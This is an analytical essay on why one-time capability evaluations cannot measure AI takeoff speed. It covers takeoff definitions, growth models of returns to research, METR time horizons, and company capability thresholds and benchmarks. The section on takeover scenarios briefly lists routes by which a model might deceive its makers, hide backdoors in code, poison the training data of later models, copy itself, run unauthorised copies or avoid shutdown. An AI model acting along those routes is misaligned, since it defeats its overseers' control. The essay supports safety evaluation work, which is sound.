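# Why a capability evaluation at one point in time cannot measure AI takeoff speed

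## What takeoff speed means and how it differs from a capability score

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability at important work to AI with far greater ability, and takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems help with the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, which then help more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI, refers to this process by its common name, recursive self-improvement.

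A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do at one time under stated conditions. Its result is a level of ability on a particular date. Measuring speed requires at least two such levels and the time between them. Forecasting speed also requires knowing what is driving the change.

### What a capability evaluation records

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced a well-known capability score, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) makes the measurements and explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

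METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. The testers then connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. The model attempts each task in the main set six times, for about a thousand runs in total, and reviewers look for runs in which it earned credit by a trick. Finally, METR fits a curve of the model's chance of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

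GPT-5, an OpenAI model that METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure refers to how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work at a stretch. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it cannot do every two-hour job. The human in the comparison is also a newcomer, more like a freelancer on a first day than an employee who knows the project. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously from those in software.

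With these conditions attached, the score is informative, but it gives no information about how long OpenAI took to get from one hour to two, or how long the next doubling would take.

### Level, rate, acceleration and feedback

A savings account is a fair comparison. Its balance on a given day, say £10,000, is a level, and its growth, say £300 a month, is a rate. If it was growing by only £200 a month a year ago, its growth has accelerated. This could be because the owner got a raise and started paying in more, or because the larger balance earns more interest. Only the interest is a feedback loop, because it is money produced by money already in the account, and the interest rate is the strength of that loop. A single balance shows the level, but not the rate of growth, the acceleration or the strength of the loop.

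METR's time horizons show the same distinction in AI. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes is a level. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set, it reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a rate of slightly more than threefold growth a year. Acceleration would appear as a shorter doubling time if we count progress in doublings. But a horizon that kept doubling every seven months would already be accelerating when measured in hours, and which scale to use is a separate dispute.

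You cannot tell from a steeper line on a chart why it steepened. To find the cause at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

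Even taken at face value, that figure is like the interest paid this month. The strength of the loop is closer to the interest rate, because it is how much extra pace the next gain in ability will bring. In AI, this strength may well change over time, since researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. If an account's interest rate fell as its balance rose, its growth might hardly accelerate at all.

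Attempts to measure the loop often start from uplift, which is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Uplift can differ greatly from the pace of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls at Anthropic guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, when METR put the company's overall speed-up at about two times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

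A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards, although Anthropic defines its threshold for AI research as a pace of two years of progress in one year.

### Three definitions of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff speed, for Bostrom, is the calendar time between AI of roughly human level and AI far more intelligent than all of present humanity put together. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, also gives Bostrom's simple formula for what happens in between:

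rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The rate at which a system gets smarter is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. A system that works on its own improvement adds to optimization power, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance grows at least as fast.

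The problem with this definition is its endpoints. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the rival proposals, includes an objection from the researcher Tobias Baumann. He argues that AI will probably surpass people in some domains and not in others, so there may be no moment when it reaches "human level". The time horizon results support his objection so far, since they differ greatly between fields.

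In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined takeoff speed by the growth of world economic output. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Someone who thinks output will never double in a year expects neither. Even a slow takeoff would be rapid by current standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At today's normal rate of about 3%, doubling takes more than two decades.

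The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for people, human output stays near 100 units a year, and AI output starts at about 1 unit and triples every year. Total output in successive years is then about 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. The last step is the first one-year doubling. Output rose from 101 to 200 in the four years before it, and even a little growth in human output would make that a full doubling. By Christiano's test, the takeoff is therefore slow, although only five years pass between an economy that looks ordinary and one that has just doubled in a year.

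Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines takeoff by what AI can do, as Bostrom does, but with an earlier starting point. The period runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that the switch would be profitable, organisations could make it within a year if they gave it priority, and there is enough computing power to run all the copies of the AI that the work requires. Davidson concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and AI might already have transformed the world by 50%.

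Davidson then describes takeoff in terms of distance and speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) it takes to train the 100% system than the 20% one, and Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much. In the best-guess version of the model, covering this distance takes about 12 years when human investment alone drives progress, and about five years when AI also takes over a growing share of research and other work. Both runs have the same starting ability and the same distance but differ in this feedback from AI, so no test of the 20% system at the start could distinguish them.

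When Davidson let all the inputs vary, the median takeoff time fell to about three years. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in one in ten simulations and more than 12.5 years in another one in ten, so the model leaves more uncertainty about takeoff speed than its median suggests.

The definitions so far describe takeoff speed as the time between two conditions, but it can also be defined as a rate. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra imagines that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would then happen in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think centuries of technological progress would arrive within months or less of the first vastly superhuman AI. Those who expect a slow one still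 think the world would become unrecognisable within years, while many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly.

These measures can give different results for the same history. Suppose Davidson's central forecast came true and AI took three years to go from 20% of tasks to 100%, then reached superintelligence in less than a year, as Davidson also guesses. Bostrom starts measuring roughly where Davidson stops, so by his measure the takeoff would take under a year, which counts as moderate if it lasted months. In a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander counts Davidson's forecast among those that he and others used to call "slow".

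The result of Christiano's test depends on how quickly businesses put AI to work. If they adopt it promptly, world output might complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. If they adopt it slowly, output might barely grow until superintelligence arrives and then double within a year, which would count as a fast takeoff. Partly for this reason, Davidson prefers to measure AI's abilities, which can grow explosively while their effect on the economy is small or late. However, nobody has a good way to measure what percentage of cognitive tasks AI can perform, whereas statisticians already publish output figures.

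Some of the confusion about takeoff speed comes from the word "slow", which often means smooth, with no sudden jump. A smooth takeoff can still be short. Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises gradually from each millimetre to the next but is still steep.

### Why the speed matters for safety

Much of the concern about takeoff speed comes from a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a point at which AI systems can do all the work of AI research, and companies can run far more copies of them than there are leading human researchers. In this scenario, the copies improve AI software, such as training methods and model designs, and each improvement makes the next generation of automated researchers better. This loop could run on chips that companies already own,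 without waiting years for new chip factories to be built. It requires only ordinary improvements, not a sudden breakthrough.

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research faces three obstacles: further improvements get harder to find, computing power for experiments is limited, and each new model can take months to train. Forethought judges that the loop could plausibly overcome all three, in which case much more capable systems might follow within months of full automation.

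Takeoff speed determines how long people have to prepare for a danger after noticing it. Bostrom expected a takeoff lasting decades to give governments time to react and developers time to test each slightly stronger system before building the next. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly says that the pace at which progress is now accelerating determines how quickly the risks grow.

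The same correct evaluation result can leave enough time to prepare or too little, depending on how fast progress is afterward. Suppose an evaluation correctly shows that models are two years from a dangerous ability at today's pace of progress, and the necessary security takes 18 months to build. If the pace holds, the security will be ready six months early. If the pace doubles just after the evaluation, the ability will arrive in 12 months, six months before the security is ready.

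METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single time horizon evaluation. That is tolerable when months pass between models, but much less so if each model helps build its successor within weeks. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power would also become outdated quickly, because better software gets more capability from the same chips.

Some researchers object that calendar time is the wrong unit. They think what matters is how much AI safety work people complete before the dangerous systems exist, and AI that speeds up research in general could speed up that work too. This is a good objection for laboratory work, but a weaker one for new laws, international agreements and secure buildings, which take months or years however fast the research goes.

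## Why two laboratories with the same score can be on different paths

Two AI companies can have equally capable systems, equally automated research and the same recent rate of progress, yet a year and a half later one can be more than ten times as far along as the other. The difference depends on whether the research gets harder faster than the AI systems doing it improve, which a capability evaluation doesn't show.

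### The growth model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's Forethought report on the software intelligence explosion starts with a toy example. A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power an AI researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two. The easy ideas are now gone, so the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

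Now suppose that ideas run out more slowly, so that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and four finish the third in a little over a month. The times shrink so quickly that, in theory, the workforce becomes infinite after eight months. Growth is steady in the case between these two, where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because twice as many researchers finish it in the same two months.

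The general model replaces papers and researchers with three quantities:

- S is software capability, meaning how much useful research AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips. An improvement doubles S if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.
- E is cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that people and AI systems have ever put into improving AI software.
- r is the returns to research, meaning how many times S doubles each time E doubles.

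The first equation links them:

S = k × E^r

The constant k only sets the units. Each gain is harder than the last because doubling E means matching all the work done so far. Eth and Davidson support this form partly by analogy with solar panels and transistors, whose cost fell for decades by a roughly steady percentage with each doubling of total production. They concede that the pattern might not carry over to AI software.

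The second equation closes the feedback loop. When AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, the work they complete each month is proportional to their capability:

dE/dt = c × S

Here t is time in months, dE/dt is the effort added per month, and c is a constant that depends on how many chips the company gives to research.

From these two equations we can work out how long each doubling of S takes. To double S, the laboratory must multiply E by 2^(1/r). Suppose r is 0.7 and the field has put in 100 units of effort so far. The multiplier is then about 2.69, so the first doubling takes E from 100 to 269, which is 169 units of new work. The second doubling has to multiply 269 by 2.69 again, and this takes about 455 units, or 2.69 times as much new work as the first. But the AI systems now get through work twice as fast, so the time needed rises only by a factor of 2.69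 ÷ 2, or about 1.35. In general:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for this doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress speeds up. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant. Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1.

The model leaves out the effort wasted when many researchers work at once. Ten people usually get less done in one month than one person would in ten months, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. Eth and Davidson expect that including this effect would bring the fast and slow paths somewhat closer together but would not change the path at r = 1.

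### North and South

Imagine two laboratories, North and South, that have each handed all their research to AI systems and have a fixed number of chips. Their best models get the same score today, and both laboratories need six months for the next doubling of software capability. To be generous to the test, assume that its score reports S exactly. In North r is 2, and in South it is 0.7. The formula gives these times, in months:

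| Doubling of software capability | North (r = 2) | South (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| Third | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 19.7 |
| All five | about 17 | about 59 |

North's software becomes 32 times as capable, which takes five doublings, in less than a year and a half, while South's takes almost five years. A tester would get identical results from both laboratories today and again in six months, when each has exactly doubled its capability. After 12 months, North would be at 5.8 times its starting level and South at 3.4 times. After 18 months, the figures would be about 68 and 5.3.

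If both laboratories begin with the same accumulated effort, South has to do about four times as much new research as North for its first doubling. It can keep up with North at the start only by running about four times as many copies of its model, or by getting more research out of its chips in some other way. This would not show up in the score, because a model gets the same score however many copies of it are running.

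Real competitors probably have fairly similar values of r, since they hire from the same pool of people and look for the same kinds of improvement. For forecasting, it is therefore more useful to treat North and South as two possible futures for one laboratory. Its staff can know their model's score precisely without knowing which future to expect.

To forecast a takeoff with this model, you need the first doubling time as well as r, because r is not itself a speed. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 but the first doubling after full automation takes only a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year even though progress slows throughout. In a more extreme example, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Software then doubles 30 times in the first year, compared with about six doublings of overall AI capacity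 a year when the report came out. North, with its higher r, would double its software only two or three times in the first year.

### What one, two or three scores can identify

A single score gives only a level, and the size of that level depends partly on convention. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the level of AI technology has no natural units, so researchers can infer returns to research only from ratios between growth rates. For example, a model's METR time horizon is shorter if testers require an 80% success rate instead of 50%, but Kwa, West and colleagues found the same doubling time with either requirement.

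Two scores give an average rate over the period between them. North and South both double their starting level in six months, but three months in, North would be at 1.37 times that level and South at 1.45 times. South is about to fall behind, but it would be slightly ahead at this point because its progress is fastest at the beginning. Two tests six months apart would not show this difference.

With a third score, you can see whether the rate has changed. If the growth model is correct, you can even calculate r. Let q be the second doubling time divided by the first. Rearranging the formula gives:

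r = 1 ÷ (1 + log₂ q)

For North, q is 4.2 ÷ 6, or about 0.71, which correctly gives an r of 2. But small errors matter much more when r is close to 1. Suppose a first doubling takes six months. If the second takes five and a half, r is about 1.14, and if it takes six and a half, r is about 0.90. If progress is actually steady, an error of half a month could therefore produce a forecast of an explosion or a slowdown. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the same point about feedback loops in general. Their behaviour is extremely sensitive to small differences near the borderline, while measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

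Ord's more basic objection is that the calculation assumes r stays constant as capability rises, which nobody can check from a short stretch of data. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. A forecaster who assumes a constant r above 1 would expect capability to become infinite by a definite date. But the growth rate could instead keep rising by ten percentage points a month, and capability would then grow extremely fast without ever becoming infinite. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion to infinity. Returns above the borderline are still some evidence for one.

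This matters for North, whose doubling times never add up to more than about 20 and a half months, however many doublings we include. Taken literally, this means its capability becomes infinite by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and gives a physical reason why it would not happen. Each turn of the feedback loop takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time, because a company has to build and train an improved system before that system can do any research. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, and each turn improves the system by a fixed percentage, progress eventually settles at a fast but steady exponential rate. Early scores from North would look much the same whether this minimum was a week or two months.

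Scores don't show what caused a change, however many you collect. Suppose South buys enough chips just after its first doubling to bring its stock to 1.9 times the original. Its second doubling now takes 4.2 months instead of 8.1, the same as North's. Both laboratories would have the same scores at the start, at six months and at just over ten months, and anyone who applied the formula would conclude that r was 2 in both. But South sped up because it bought chips. If it buys no more, its third doubling takes 5.7 months, while North's takes three.

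A long record of scores from before automation has the same weakness. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that when progress is steady, the returns to research equal one growth rate divided by another:

returns to research = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. Two companies could each triple their algorithmic efficiency every year and release equally capable models on the same dates, while one doubles its research effort each year and the other multiplies it by five. Calculated with logarithms, the first company's returns to research effort would be about 1.6 and the second's about 0.7. The companies would be on opposite sides of the dividing line even if their scores matched for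 a decade.

To do this calculation for a real company, you would need to know how much computing power it used to train each model, because capability rises both with computing power and with better algorithms. You would also need to know how fast its research effort was growing, counting staff, experiments and the computing power that runs its AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found little data on training since 2024, and none on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

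Even an acceleration caused by AI may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", which can happen when AI is good at improving only some parts of the training process. For example, if a company's low-level chip software runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress would speed up during this improvement and then slow again, unless AI had also started to help with the parts holding back the rest. Three scores taken at the height of a growth spurt could look just like North's.

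### When a single level is informative

The best objection to this argument is that the feedback loop cannot start until AI is good enough at AI research, which a capability evaluation can test. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop as starting to compound once AI systems reach expert-level ability in AI research. If this is right, a model's capability level is evidence about the future. Failure at most research tasks is good evidence that full automation has not arrived, and success at nearly all of them is a reason to prepare for it.

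This objection holds for the start of a takeoff. The mathematician I. J. Good went further when he introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. Cunningham and colleagues reject this inference because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could still prevent an explosion. At South, for example, AI does all of the research, but progress still slows.

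More able AI researchers do more research, so a capability score gives some information about how fast a takeoff would begin. Forethought uses this reasoning to estimate a starting pace, and guesses that full automation might cut the doubling time for software efficiency from about six months to one or two. But that estimate also depends on how many AI researchers a company can run and how much each one gets done. The first systems to match human experts might have to compute for thousands of seconds to produce as much useful work as an expert does in one second of thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Another company's model could reach the same standard with far less computation, so that company would start with a much larger workforce. Both models would get the same score on a test that records only whether they completed the work.

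The cost of running a model might matter even more after the start. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency, which is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Both have to improve quickly enough for software progress to keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down everything else. If AI only learns to do more kinds of task, the company has to spread the same computing power across all of them, and the AI workforce does not grow. Two models that can do the same share of research tasks today could therefore lead to very different futures, depending on how fast each company is cutting the cost of running its model.

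Tadepalli's model also makes it less clear what level of capability to test for. In the growth model above, the loop begins when AI can do all the research. In Tadepalli's, people always keep some of the tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough and efficiency keeps up. A company that waited for a test to show full automation could therefore go through an entire explosion of this kind without seeing a positive result.

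## The case for thresholds on AI research benchmarks

AI companies have mostly prepared for a takeoff by setting capability thresholds rather than trying to measure its speed. They test each new model to see whether it needs stronger safeguards. Defenders of this approach can accept that a capability evaluation doesn't measure takeoff speed, because they think nobody needs to know the speed if the safeguards are ready before the models are dangerous.

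### From takeover scenarios to tests

The tests grew out of stories about how an AI system might take power from people. In a typical story, like those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a system improves itself, deceives its makers, copies itself to computers they do not control, and then breaks into other systems or designs a weapon. Nearly all of these are actions that a tester can ask a model to perform. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a team that later became METR tested whether the model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, and found that it did all three badly.

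Newer lists of dangers have the same form. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from its own models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reproduces its eight routes from a misbehaving model to a catastrophe. For example, the model might hide backdoors in code, poison the training data of later models, or run unauthorised copies of itself. A tester can set up a trial of each route.

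Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, which warned that with recursive self-improvement, a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". Such a burst would happen across a whole company over weeks or months, as people, models and chips work together, so testers can't ask a model to produce one. They instead checked whether a model could do a piece of AI research, the closest task they could give it.

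### Acting before the speed is known

A capability threshold is meant to work like a flood warning level in a town beside a river. If houses flood when the water reaches five metres, the town can make it a rule that everyone leaves when the gauge reads three. Nobody has to forecast how fast the river will rise, as long as people can get out in the time it takes to rise those two metres.

In 2026, OpenAI used thresholds to decide how to handle its models' hacking ability, and it did not need an estimate of how quickly that ability was growing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each type of danger. A model that reaches the High threshold cannot be deployed until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity. When it tested the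 next model, GPT-6 Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it slowed the release, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. OpenAI released Astra in September as its first model at the Critical level. By then, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking.

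The example also shows why "cannot rule out" is a useful standard. OpenAI acted on its doubts without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. A company that waited for agreement about takeoff speed would probably wait a long time, since even Davidson's single model produced estimates from under a year to more than 12 years.

This is a strong case for dangers that come from what one model can do for one attacker. Thresholds are harder to apply to AI research because the danger there comes from a process inside the company. The danger can therefore begin with a model that the public never sees, and the tests have to serve as a proxy for the process.

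### What the benchmarks measure

The early benchmarks for AI research scored models on manageable pieces of the work. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 75 past machine learning competitions, so a model's entry can be ranked against those of human competitors. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether models can reproduce the results of 20 recent research papers from scratch. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, gave models and human experts the same seven open-ended engineering problems. The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours for each problem, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

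PostTrainBench is more recent and closer to what AI companies do. An agent gets ten hours, one powerful chip and a language model that has had only its basic training, and has to train the model further to improve its score on a given test.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still work correctly. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much as a researcher works through a series of experiments, but on a smaller scale. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

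This is impressive progress, and the test has an advantage over most benchmarks because its score is not capped at 100%. But 52 is the ratio of two running times for one small program. If speeding up code took a tenth of a researcher's week, a model that did it instantly would save half a day. The speedup might also be much smaller on the code that trains Anthropic's largest models, because that code may already run closer to its maximum efficiency.

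The benchmarks also leave out the choice of what to work on. In one Anthropic project, AI agents had to find out how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

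Anthropic has tried to test judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whose next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. These results show that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor.

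Benchmarks also omit the shortage of computing power. A benchmark gives each model a fixed allowance and doesn't account for the experiments that someone else could have run on the same chips. In a real company, teams compete for those chips, and part of a researcher's skill is knowing which experiments justify using them. Much of the work also can't be graded automatically, such as deciding to distrust a surprising result or to drop a project after three months.

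The most important thing these benchmarks leave out, for measuring takeoff speed, is a comparison with research done without AI. A model might pass every test yet hardly speed up the company's progress, because something else was holding it back. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and argues that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies.

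### When the tests run out

A threshold requires a test that can still show a model has not reached it. By early 2026, Anthropic had largely run out of such tests for AI research. On CORE-Bench, for example, where a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later.

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On a second set, based on scaled-down versions of the company's own projects, it scored 0.613, above a threshold of 0.6 that was based on the judgement of the set's designer. A score below the threshold would have shown that the model was not yet equal to an entry-level researcher. Because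 Opus 4.6 scored above it, the test could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level, but it did not show that it had.

Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could, with better tools and within three months, become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The company reported that none of them thought it could. They said the model could not manage a vague task lasting a week and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

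METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%, so an answer from someone who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as reassuring. The survey's title and wording suggested it was meant to rule the danger out. Five people had at first given a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify what they meant. One never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

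METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it judged Anthropic's published evidence inadequate to support that conclusion. It relied largely on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the fact that the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR's review was not fully independent, because Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although Anthropic removed nothing.

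METR's most important criticism was that progress could speed up massively without full automation, for example if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, so this criticism would have applied even to a perfect survey. METR recommended that Anthropic also report measures that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research over time.

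By August, Anthropic had a harder test called CoBench. It measures what share of problems a model can trace to their root cause, using problems that the company's staff had already solved. To keep the test difficult, Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

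These numbers are hard to turn into a distance from the threshold. Mythos Preview's score would have been higher if Anthropic had not removed the problems it was best at. Model 2 is well ahead of the other two models on CoBench, but only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates the capabilities of a model built for internal research. Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports. Its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios.

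Companies can build harder tests, but doing so takes time and money. To time two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, a company would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work before it tested any model. The faster models improve, the more likely a test is to be too easy by the time it is finished.

### Thresholds that are rates

Better benchmarks would help less than they could because the companies' thresholds depend on pace as well as ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as in effect since July, has one condition about ability and another about pace, and a model line crosses the threshold by meeting either. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework combine the two in a similar way.

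| Company | Condition about ability | Condition about pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman AI research scientist | A new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
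| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

OpenAI also has a lower threshold, called High, which a model reaches when it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models had reached it as of July.

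OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress to be five times as fast as in 2024, while Anthropic's threshold requires it to be twice as fast as before. Progress at three times the old pace could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

A hard enough benchmark could, in principle, show that a model meets a condition about ability, but no benchmark score can show that a company meets Anthropic's condition about pace, which is making two years of progress in one. To check that condition, Anthropic first has to work out how fast its models are improving overall, and the newest model's score is only one data point for that estimate. It then has to compare this rate with the one it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Finally, it has to judge whether automation is plausibly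 a large part of the reason for any speedup, and whether the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The threshold depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In the current policy, Anthropic gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold a year, with threefold gains from both computing power and better algorithms. Twice this pace means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. But in a 2025 version of the policy, the company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. By that baseline, twice the pace is more than 1,000-fold. A year of 100-fold growth would exceed the first threshold but fall far below the second.

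Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that "double" meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity.

Anthropic's policy allows the company to act before it has observed a doubling in the pace of progress, if it expects one. This is sensible, because a company can only observe a doubled pace after some time at that pace. But expecting a doubling requires forecasting the speed of progress, which thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

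The August report shows that the condition is awkward to apply. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast. It judged that it had not reached the threshold. Rodriguez recounts that the company invited METR to examine this claim, which led to the eleven-week assessment.

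The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The central estimate is just under a doubling, but the interval extends well to either side. METR compared Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's own earlier pace, so if AI was already helping before October 2025, a comparison with research that had little help from AI would give a higher number.

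People can reasonably disagree about whether this evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has, Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would report in the coming weeks on where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

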